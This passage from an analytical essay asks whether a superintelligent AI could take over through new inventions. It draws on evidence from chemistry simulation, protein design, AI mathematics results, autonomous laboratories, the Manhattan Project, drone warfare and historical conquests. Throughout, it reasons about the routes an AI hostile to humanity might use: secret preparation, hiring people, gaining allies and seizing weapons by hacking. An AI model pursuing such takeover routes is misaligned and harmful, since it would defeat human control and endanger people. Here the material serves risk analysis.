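Skala's success also undermines the claim by the head of the nanotechnology company that codes accurate enough for mechanosynthesis would need computing time that grows as *N*^7 and could simulate nothing bigger than helium. Methods with about that scaling are routine for small molecules, and Luise and colleagues used them to produce much of their training data. In effect, they built a large table of results without measuring anything new. An AI could do the same for small pieces of a molecular machine, as the more optimistic commenters had hoped.

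How useful that would be depends on how much accuracy a design needs. A reaction's rate depends exponentially on the energy barrier *E* that the molecules have to get over:

*rate ∝ e^(−E/RT)*

Here *R* is the gas constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, *RT* is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole, so an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in the barrier makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about five. On a standard set of 76 barriers, Skala's average error was 1.75 kilocalories per mole, or a factor of about 19, so a reaction predicted to take one second might take 19. That is accurate enough to reject most bad designs, but not to run a factory in which the wanted reaction must reliably run faster than a similar unwanted one.

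Skala also has gaps that matter for nanomachines. The weak attraction between neighbouring molecules affects how small moving parts stick and slide, but Skala leaves it to a separate, older correction. Skala has also had little training on transition metals. Luise and colleagues expect trouble with strongly correlated systems, where electrons affect one another so much that training data is hard to produce even with the slower methods.

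### Faster simulation of moving atoms

A machine's designer also has to know how its atoms move. A simulation typically advances them in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), so following a protein for one millisecond takes a trillion steps. Running DFT at every step would take far too much computation, so simulators use a force field, a set of simpler rules for how atoms push and pull on one another. Machine learning has made these rules much better. titotal calls this the one area where machine learning is well established. According to a review quoted in the same post, a laptop can now do some studies that used to need a supercomputer.

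The main doubt is whether these simulations match real materials. In *UniFFBench*, Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025) tested six leading force fields meant to work for almost any element. They found that models that did very well on computational benchmarks often failed to match experimental measurements, which they call a "reality gap". Most such models learn from DFT, so this supports titotal's warning that they inherit its errors.

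An AI could work around bad predictions if it could identify them. In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) trained a second program, PROBE, to estimate how reliable a force field's prediction is for a given molecule, and tested it on 3.76 million molecules kept out of its training. A designer with a good tool of this kind could keep to structures whose behavior it can predict, as Yudkowsky suggested. But PROBE defines errors as differences from calculations that take more computing. If those calculations are wrong about a new kind of machine, the tool may not detect the error.

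titotal's scepticism about chatbots has aged faster than the physics. The later post reported that scientists at a conference mentioned language models only as a joke, and titotal would not trust one to prepare an important simulation. By October 2026, researchers were adapting language-model agents to run GW calculations themselves, the subject of *Enabling large language model agents for high-fidelity many-body perturbation theory calculations* (2026). Such agents could save a great deal of human labour, although a GW calculation has the same errors whoever sets it up.

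### How often designed proteins work

Proteins are the best test of one-shot design, because the mail-order plan starts with them and laboratories now routinely make and test computer-designed ones. The 2023 essay described AlphaFold as a tool for narrowing down candidates before experiments, not a replacement for experiments. That is still broadly true, but scientists now have to test far fewer candidates.

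In *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025), Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues used AlphaFold to design proteins that attach to a chosen target. Between 10 and 100 percent of their designs worked, depending on the target. Antibodies have been harder to design. In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), the company Chai Discovery reported testing up to 20 designs against each of 52 targets. About 16 percent of the designs attached, and half of the targets had at least one design that did.

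Some targets must be much harder than others for Chai's program. If every design had an independent 16 percent chance of working, 20 tries would succeed for about 97 percent of targets, but Chai succeeded for only half. Designs for the same target tend to fail together, so ordering more of them from the same program helps less than the 16 percent average suggests.

Enzymes have to carry out a reaction as well as attach to a molecule. Listov and colleagues (2025), in *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes*, designed enzymes for a reaction that no known natural enzyme evolved to perform. The best were about as efficient as a typical natural enzyme and didn't need the many rounds of laboratory improvement that earlier designs had needed. This is impressive evidence for Yudkowsky's side, though the reaction is a simple one that chemists have used as a test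 for decades.

The proteins in a first nanofactory would have a much harder task, because they would have to fit together, move in order and respond to instructions. Suppose the nanofactory needed 20 new proteins, and each design had a 50 percent chance of working. If the AI ordered one design for each protein and mixed them, all 20 would work about once in a million attempts. If a laboratory first tested ten designs for each protein, the AI would have about a 98 percent chance of finding a working version of all 20. This assumes that failures are independent, which Chai's results contradict, and that parts that work separately also work together. Even so, one round of 200 tests would help far more than any likely improvement in the calculations. The tests might take only a few weeks, but the AI would need a laboratory that could measure what each protein did and report back. The original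 plan needed only somebody to mix the vials.

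## Tests of AI systems in mathematics and in the laboratory

If Kelly is right about experiments, AI should advance fastest in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, and more slowly in fields where researchers have to set up apparatus and wait for results, such as biology. By the end of 2026 there was a good deal of evidence from both fields, though from very different kinds of test.

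### Mathematics

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* such pairs. Erdős thought that no arrangement could do much better, so the largest possible count would grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements whose count grows at least as fast as *n*^1.014, an exponent that the mathematician Will Sawin later worked out from the model's proof. Outside mathematicians checked the argument. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, several of the experts OpenAI consulted noted that a proof of the conjecture would have been mathematically much richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually require new insights.

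In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alpöge's own timeline, which starts with a related OpenAI result on 6 October and ends with the finished proof 41 days later, on 16 November. Alpöge chose the line of attack, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Claude received repeated guidance over months. The same report contrasts this with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

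Checking the proof took even less time. Alpöge released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software verify each step of an argument. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks on university computers, all of which had finished without errors by the following day. Anthropic's next big result, released on 2 December, was also checked quickly. It is a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every well-behaved linear rule for moving the points of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three separate checking programs had accepted the proof within four days.

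These are the models' best results, and they don't tell us how often the models fail. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the announcement concerns one that it solved. Still, thought and computing were enough to answer questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the unit distance proof contained nothing "fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The model applied existing tools where nobody had succeeded in using them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do the same with the scientific literature.

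Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, responded to the Riemann proof by saying that the methods behind it should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Most laboratory questions fit that description. But an AI that learns by trial and error needs a great many results, and a laboratory can produce them only as fast as the reactions run and the staff can keep up, while proof-checking software is limited only by the speed of the computers.

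### Analysing data and working at the bench

Much of laboratory science is also desk work, which AI does quickly. In one case from *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), researchers who study immune cells gave GPT-5 Pro their own experimental data, and it gave them an explanation that they had missed despite their expertise. They thought that having this explanation within minutes of analysing the data would have saved them a lot of time. GPT-5 Pro also recommended several further experiments, which the researchers would still have to carry out before they could publish.

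AI has also helped beginners more with computer tasks than with hands-on work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, cites a study of eight sets of biological tasks that can be done entirely on a computer. Novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the Internet. The review also cites a trial of hands-on work, in which the benefit was much smaller.

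In that trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of the time as well as the Internet, and the other 76 to use the Internet alone. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and participants could try each one as often as they liked. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

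Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) finished a core set of three tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the Internet group. This difference could easily be due to chance, but so few people finished that the trial could not rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI could do anything from cutting the completion rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6.

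The partial results were somewhat better for AI. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the Internet group. The AI group also needed fewer attempts and finished about six days sooner on average. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When all the tasks were pooled in a statistical model, the estimated benefit on a typical task was about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The improvement looks modest, and part of it came from needing fewer attempts, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares expect better thinking to save time.

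Experts and people with strong forecasting records had expected more. In a companion survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the Internet group would finish the core tasks. They may have been optimistic partly because the models had done well on written tests. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models the novices could use, had outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

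Hong and colleagues give some reasons why good answers didn't lead to good results. The models often gave wrong details on one of the harder tasks, and beginners couldn't tell. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed the models a photograph of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video shows how to hold a pipette or what a healthy dish of cells looks like. The twelve scientists interviewed in *Beyond the Desk* (2026), who do hands-on research in fields from nuclear fusion to the study of primates, similarly thought AI lacked the practical know-how that people pick up by doing the work. They also worried that a mistake by an AI could ruin an expensive experiment.

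The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported larger benefits. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on leading models. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a sensitive biological procedure, and the institute's internal studies found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The fivefold figure is for writing plans, so it fits the large benefits that other researchers have found for desk work and doesn't necessarily conflict with Hong and colleagues' result.

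None of this is good evidence about a superintelligence. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites work in which newer models gave accurate guidance through an entire procedure. The trial also measured what beginners could do with advice, while an AI trying to take over through new inventions might hire professionals. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which an AI would have to obtain.

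### The A-Lab

An AI that could operate robots would not depend on a beginner to carry out its experiments. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) surveys laboratories in which software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Its examples include a robot that moves around a chemistry laboratory and Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to run chemical experiments.

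The best-known example is the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its builders reported in November 2023 that in 17 days of continuous operation it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, more than two a day. The targets came from computer predictions. Robots mixed and heated powders, an X-ray instrument measured the products, and software identified them and adjusted the recipe after a failure.

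A group of chemists that included Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London soon reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that about two thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds. The predictions had put each element in its own fixed place in the crystal, but in the known versions some of the elements share places at random. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

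The dispute does not clearly support either side of the argument over thinkism. The robots worked quickly and made powders. The critics reanalyzed existing measurements, without making any of the compounds again, and found fault with the predictions and the identification of the products. A much better reasoner might have avoided these mistakes. But when an automated laboratory misinterprets its results, the errors carry into the next round of experiments, so speed helps much less without reliable measurement.

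### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

The most detailed account of a newer automated laboratory comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues set out to make a protein more cheaply. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of ingredients extracted from cells instead of in living cells. The mixture's many ingredients affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to predict.

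GPT-5 designed the recipes in batches, for plastic plates with 384 tiny wells each. For the first batch, it relied only on what it had learned in training. A program rejected any design the robots could not carry out. The robots filled the wells, left the mixtures to react, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly they glowed, since the test protein is fluorescent. GPT-5 received the measurements, wrote notes on them and designed the next batch.

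After six rounds in six months, the best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698, and the yield rose by 27 percent. The laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes, a tiny fraction of those possible, since twenty ingredients at only three amounts each would give about 3.5 billion. Only two of the 480 plates in the main series had a basic design error.

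People still did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared the solutions, and loaded and unloaded the machines. GPT-5's early notes flagged very different results from identical wells. The staff then tested the solutions by hand and changed several of them, which cut the typical variation from over 40 percent to 17 percent. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. It had suggested various enzymes too, but most of them weren't for sale, so nobody tested them.

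It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's reasoning, because the largest jump came in the fourth round, when several things changed at once. GPT-5 got a computer, Internet access and the paper that described the previous record, while the staff switched to a better DNA template and improved the cell extract. Before GPT-5 saw that paper, it had proposed several of the ingredients that were important in it, which is some evidence of useful foresight. Other evidence suggests that such foresight was limited. For the first three rounds, a second AI acting as a senior scientist graded the designs before they were tested, and Smith and colleagues could not establish that designs with higher grades performed better.

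In an interview summarized in *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, on the website of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Ginkgo's chief executive attributes the result to running experiments around the clock and sharing data among many parallel hypotheses. He too does not credit superior intelligence. He sells automated laboratories, so he has an interest in this explanation, but it is consistent with the rest of the evidence.

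The campaign also shows a difficulty with replacing a slow test with a quick one. The robots used small wells, but the comparison with the old record used larger tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. Results from the wells alone would have put the six best recipes that Smith and colleagues list in almost the reverse order. The recipe that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield of the six in the wells, at 0.29 grams per litre, but yielded 3.04 grams per litre in tubes.

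OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that its results cover one protein and one system, and that the laboratory work still needs experienced operators. When the team tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins, a standard test clearly showed six, and a more sensitive test detected nine. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant.

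### How long a round takes

Each round used the results of the one before, so the rounds had to run in sequence. The six rounds took six months, or about 30 days each, but the last three took only two months, or about 20 days each. A 20-hour reaction takes up about 4 percent of a 20-day round. The other 19 days must have gone mostly to designing and filling as many as 128 plates, preparing solutions, waiting for machines that Ginkgo also used for other work, and fixing whatever had gone wrong.

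Better thinking mainly reduces the number of rounds. A designer who understood the mixture perfectly would need only one round, to confirm the answer. It can also shorten each round, because an AI can analyse the data immediately and plan the machines' time better. But thought alone doesn't fill a plate or make the protein form sooner. Suppose that, with everything ready and no queue, the physical work of a round would take two days. That figure is only a guess, but it allows a rough comparison:

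| | 20 days per round | 2 days per round |
|---|---|---|
| Six rounds | 120 days | 12 days |
| Three rounds | 60 days | 6 days |
| One round | 20 days | 2 days |

An AI better at designing recipes would move down the table. To move to the right, it would also need free robots, stocked shelves and people or machines to load them. As with Amdahl's law, the part of a round that thinking cannot shorten soon limits the overall speedup. Even so, an AI that made both improvements could finish in two days what would take 120 days at the pace of the last three rounds.

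The Ginkgo experiments took months, but most of the delay came from ordinary handling and organisation rather than from natural processes, so the campaign is not straightforward evidence for Kelly. Even the 20 hours were not entirely fixed, since Ginkgo ran some plates for only six hours with shaking when a suitable machine was free.

However, the saving is possible only because this reaction is quick. If Ginkgo had been studying something that took 30 days to grow, six rounds would have taken at least six months, however good the planning. A faster thinker could then save time only by needing fewer rounds or finding a quicker test. Ageing, which is Kelly's example, takes even longer to study.

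GPT-5 also needed several rounds for a fairly modest goal. It was improving a recipe that already worked, and its first batch of 7,502 recipes, designed without any data, did not beat the record. It beat the record only in the fourth round, with the help described above. A superintelligence would presumably do much better, and nobody can infer from GPT-5's results how many rounds it would need. But the mail-order protein scenario allows it only one round to produce a machine that nobody has ever built.

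### Laboratories that people built

Newer systems are taking over some of the work that Ginkgo's staff did. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) describes ProtoPilot, which plans an experiment, writes the code for the robots and revises the procedure based on the results. Its developers included the revision step because laboratory automation "rarely succeeds" on the first attempt. Samples get lost, reactions yield less than expected, and machines fail partway through. The developers leave tests with a wider range of instruments and harder kinds of failure to future work.

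In *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025), AI agents improved a method of building short strands of DNA one unit at a time, until each step worked 97.7 percent of the time on average. At that rate, an eight-unit strand, the length they tested, would come out complete about 83 percent of the time, and a 100-unit strand only about 10 percent of the time. The agents made real progress on a step they could measure, but making longer strands reliably would require further improvement.

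Automated laboratories could also help AI learn about the physical world. Smith and colleagues collected nearly 150,000 measurements in six months, which they considered enough to train a model by trial and error. This brings Yudkowsky's remark about anything that can be tested a little closer to applying to biology. A model trained on such data might need fewer rounds next time, at least for similar mixtures, but the data would be less useful for an unfamiliar kind of machine.

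All these systems work on tasks that suit them. Ginkgo's test protein glows, so a machine can measure each result within seconds of the reaction ending. The robots, instruments and supply of ingredients were in place before GPT-5 designed anything. Somebody trying to build a first nanofactory out of proteins would have to work out how to tell whether it was partly working and which part had failed. The researchers who placed carbon atoms on silicon had to build their own microscopes and make their own molecules before they could run a trial. An AI could probably design such equipment much faster, but it would have to get somebody to build it and then find out whether it worked before starting trials on the real problem.

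## What weapons programmes show about design and production

The automated laboratories described above had robots, instruments and supplies before any AI designed an experiment. People who build new weapons have often had to make their own equipment and supplies first, and the records of past programmes show how the work divided between design and production. The closest historical case to the invention route is the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War. Nobody had yet seen plutonium when the project began, three years before a plutonium bomb destroyed Nagasaki.

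### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists the spending to the end of 1945, in dollars of the time:

| Site or activity | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (enriched uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
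| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | |

Wellerstein reports in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that nearly three quarters of the project's total cost went on plant, which probably means construction and other one-off costs. He sees the project as more industrial production than scientific research. He thinks Germany never came close to a bomb because it never started an industrial programme, although its scientists were not far behind. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

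If a superintelligence had supplied finished bomb designs for free on the day the Manhattan Project began, and this had made Los Alamos and all the other research unnecessary, the United States would have saved $144 million, or just under 8 percent of the project's total cost.

A finished design would not have saved the Manhattan Project much time either. The project officially began on 13 August 1942, according to the National Park Service, and the first test explosion, which used plutonium, came 35 months later, on 16 July 1945. Hanford's first plutonium reached Los Alamos in early February 1945, so a finished design could have brought the test forward by about five months at most. The actual saving would have been smaller, because that delivery held only a small fraction of the plutonium a bomb needs. The uranium bomb would have been ready almost no sooner, because its design was finished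 by about May 1945 but there wasn't enough uranium for it until late July.

But this calculation understates what thought could have saved, because it takes the same set of plants as given. In 1942 nobody knew which method of making bomb material would work, so the project tried several at once. Oak Ridge had three kinds of uranium enrichment plant, and the heavy water plants were a backup for Hanford. A planner who knew that plutonium would work could have skipped all of these and saved another $1,032 million. Together, the two savings come to 62 percent of the total.

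That planner could also have started on Hanford immediately. Its first reactor took about a year to build, and the test explosion came a little under ten months after the reactor started up, so a planner with perfect knowledge might have produced a bomb in roughly 22 months instead of 35, about 1.6 times as fast. The bomb would still have cost more than $700 million and required a plutonium factory. The United States could afford that easily, since the whole project cost about 0.6 percent of what it spent on the war, but a small group working in secret could not have.

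### What the designers had to learn by experiment

Los Alamos could not finish designing its plutonium bomb until it had plutonium from a reactor. It first planned to use a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 physicists tested plutonium from a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge and found that it gave off far more stray neutrons than earlier samples, which had come from particle accelerators. With so many neutrons, a gun would have been too slow and the bomb would have fizzled. Scientists had suspected that a reactor might produce a troublesome form of plutonium, but they needed reactor-made plutonium to find out how serious the problem was.

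The laboratory switched to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. The squeeze had to be very even, and nobody had done anything like it before. From September 1944, experimenters placed a radioactive source inside dummy metal balls, set off explosives around them, and measured how much more radiation the metal blocked as it grew denser. They also took X-ray pictures. They were still unsure enough to use their first bomb's worth of plutonium on a test.

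A superintelligence with modern computers could have simulated much of this work. Since its last nuclear test in 1992, the United States has relied largely on simulations to maintain its arsenal. But American scientists could check those simulations against data from more than a thousand earlier tests, and no such data existed in 1944.

The uranium bomb is better evidence for Yudkowsky's side. The United States dropped it on Hiroshima without testing a complete one first, and it worked. It was close to a one-shot design, but engineers already understood its gun mechanism well, and Los Alamos had tested many of the parts separately.

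Hanford's engineers also used a method that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, which is to build something that works whichever guess is right. Soon after the first reactor reached high power, it shut itself down because the reaction was producing a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons much more strongly than anyone had expected. The engineers had given the reactor about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and filling the extra ones with fuel got it running again. The precaution avoided a long delay, but people discovered the problem only by running the reactor.

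The atomic bomb is a single case, and its material is exceptionally hard to make. The mail-order protein plan relies on common elements and on machines that copy themselves, so if it worked, it would not need a plant on the scale of Oak Ridge. The Manhattan Project is a better guide to inventions that require a scarce material or a large plant.

### Why American weapons take twelve years

Most major weapons now take much longer than the atomic bomb did. The Pentagon's major programmes take just over 12 years on average from their start to a first usable version, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The 43 programmes that have reached that point took 11 years on average, and another 17 that have not are expected to take about 12 and a half. The overall average leaves out six programmes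 that have yet to set a new date, so it will probably rise.

Those 12 years are a poor measure of any physical bottleneck, because GAO attributes much of the delay to the way the Pentagon works. The Pentagon fixes detailed requirements years in advance and then follows a rigid sequence of stages, and the finished weapon may already be obsolete. The Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling a new control system for GPS satellites after the programme had taken more than 13 years and $7 billion. An AI that didn't have to follow procurement rules could avoid much of this delay.

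Some of the delay does come from unfinished technology. The Pentagon has a faster track meant to take five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it relied on technologies that engineers had not yet shown to work in realistic conditions. Eight of these 18 are still on the track, and seven of those need more development before they can deliver anything usable. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter, a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, started with mature technologies and reached full production within five years.

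### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine and Russia revise their drones far more quickly. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American think tank CNA, concluded that the two countries develop new drones and new defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, another think tank. Between 48 and 312 such cycles would fit into the Pentagon's 12 years. This comparison overstates the difference in speed, since changing a drone's radio or warhead is much easier than designing a submarine.

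Ukraine also makes millions of drones a year, though the figures conflict. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country was making 10 million a year and aimed to reach 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Euromaidan Press' *West has luxury of studying how modern warfare works* (2026) puts output in 2025 at about four million, with a target of seven million for 2026. The KSE Institute (2025), a Ukrainian research organisation, had already given 10 million as the country's annual capacity, so Zelensky may have meant capacity rather than output. Even four million a year is about 11,000 a day, and people had been sceptical when Zelensky first promised one million.

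This speed depends heavily on things that existed before the war. Small drones use the kinds of motors, batteries, cameras and radios that factories already made for consumers. Ukrainian companies also pay for their own early research, and the army usually gets involved only once they have a working prototype, according to CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*.

Operators at the front then test each version in combat. The KSE Institute counts at least 215,000 drone strikes in the summer of 2025. The operators tell the manufacturers what went wrong, and the manufacturers change the design and send out a new version. A writer in the Kyiv Independent describes the aim as "good enough for now". Russia does much the same with its Geran attack drone. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, Russia tries out improvised changes in combat and puts the successful ones into production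 within weeks.

Ukraine's speed is weak evidence for thinkism, because its engineers progress quickly by running huge numbers of cheap, quick experiments. A superintelligence could presumably design the next version sooner and learn more from each failure. But an AI preparing in secret would have no battlefield feedback, because nobody would be jamming its drones or shooting them down.

The war also shows that a new weapon can lose its advantage within months. According to *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026), nearly half of Russia's new jet-powered drones were getting past Ukraine's defences at the beginning of summer 2026. A few months later, only 23 percent were. Production also helps defenders adapt. By early 2026, Ukrainian companies were making up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day, according to Just Security. An AI whose new weapon was only somewhat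 better than existing ones would have to win before its opponents caught up.

Better thinking might help an attacker stay ahead of countermeasures. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports a proposal by Maria Berlinska, head of the Ukrainian drone project Victory Drones. She wants engineers to forecast Russian technology six months to a year in advance so that the state can prepare. A superintelligence might be very good at such forecasting, and could have a response ready before an opponent had built each countermeasure.

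### Weapons made of software

Cyber weapons largely avoid the problem of production, because software costs almost nothing to copy. NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017, spread around the world within hours. The White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion. Kelly's objection is weak for this kind of weapon, since an AI could write and test most of it on computers.

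Damaging machinery with software is harder. Stuxnet, malware that press reports attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2009, though Iran soon replaced them. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant and reportedly tested the malware first on centrifuges of the same type. Even this malware seems to have required physical experiments, though far fewer than a bomb would.

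No cyber attack has given anyone lasting control of a country. Human attackers have mostly had narrower aims, so this is only modest evidence about what a superintelligence could do. A superintelligence might also use hacking to seize weapons that others had built, which would be an example of the capacity route.

### Conquest with a modest technical lead

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, argues that many people have a poor model of conquest when they assume that an AI starting out in a laboratory, with hardly any resources, could win only if some invention made it stronger than the rest of the world combined. He gives three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire and Francisco Pizarro the Inca empire, both for Spain and with small forces. Afonso de Albuquerque captured important ports around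 the Indian Ocean for Portugal in about six years.

Kokotajlo thinks technology helped the Spaniards win, but that their advantage was far from overwhelming. Their early guns took two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. Many gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Cortés's force was nearly destroyed several times.

Kokotajlo sees conquest as largely diplomatic. The conqueror persuades people that others are likely to accept him as ruler, and defeats his rivals one at a time, gaining allies from each victory for the next battle. Kokotajlo estimates that native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army. One of his readers adds that many local peoples were already enemies of one another, and that the Spanish at first left most local power structures in place and used the existing tribute systems.

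If he is right, an AI might take over without nanotechnology or anything else fundamentally new. He suggests that even a device that fires a soldier's rifle at exactly the right moment could give an army a large advantage. But his cases fit the capacity route better than the invention route. Cortés won mainly with other people's armies, and Europeans had spent centuries developing the ships, steel and guns he brought. Even with that help, he took more than two years to capture the Aztec capital.

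The most common objection is that disease helped Cortés win. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population before the final siege. Disease doesn't explain Afonso's victories, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. However, he took ports rather than whole empires.

It is also hard to know how typical these men were. Kokotajlo already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be others like them, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. This is some evidence of a pattern, but anyone who searches for conquerors will mostly find the ones who won. Kokotajlo estimates that between half a dozen and a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. If those count as failures, about 14 to 25 percent of expeditions like Cortés's and Pizarro's succeeded,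 though the others found no great empire to attack.

Both sides in these wars were human, so the Spanish had nothing like the lead in intelligence that a superintelligence would have, though they had more experience of meeting unfamiliar peoples and perhaps better strategy. The cases are more worrying for that reason, since a small lead was sometimes enough. They are also less useful as a comparison, because Cortés could appear in person, make promises and marry his men into local families, and an AI would have to win its allies by other means.

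### The debate over superweapons

Security specialists disagree about whether AI would change the balance of power through one decisive weapon or through many smaller advances. They mostly consider states using AI against each other, but the same question arises if an AI acts for itself.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the possibility of a "superweapon" seriously and distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals but leave them able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that ability. Their candidates for subnuclear dominance include a new generation of drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A strategic monopoly might require a way to find every submarine, or a missile defence that could stop any retaliation.

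These weapons would require very different amounts of production. The cyberweapon would need almost none. Finding every submarine would probably require sensors across a large area of ocean, and a missile defence would require many interceptors. Hendrycks and colleagues present these as possibilities and do not estimate how long any would take. They also warn that rivals who feared such a breakthrough might sabotage the project or attack its data centres, and a long construction period would give those rivals more time to do so.

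They think that if only one country had superintelligence, it might overwhelm its rivals much as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. But if Kokotajlo's account of that conquest is correct, Cortés depended more on allies than on any superweapon, so the comparison supports a somewhat different conclusion from theirs.

The atomic bomb is the best historical candidate for a superweapon, but it did not give the United States a strategic monopoly. No other country had the bomb until the Soviet test of August 1949, yet the United States did not gain control over the Soviet Union in those four years. Limited production was part of the reason, since the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946. But American leaders also chose not to start another war, and an AI might not share their reluctance.

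In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) write that general-purpose technology and long-run economic shifts have often influenced the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, for example, let ships find their longitude, and European navies could soon threaten nations that had been safe from them. Steamships and the malaria drug quinine extended the reach of European armies. These are good examples, but Pruet and colleagues chose them with hindsight, and a handful of cases can't show how often a single weapon mattered more.

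Pruet and colleagues also cite studies by RAND, an American policy research institute, on several ways progress toward AGI could affect international stability. They report that the national security community has not agreed on what it would need to keep the peace in a world with powerful AI.

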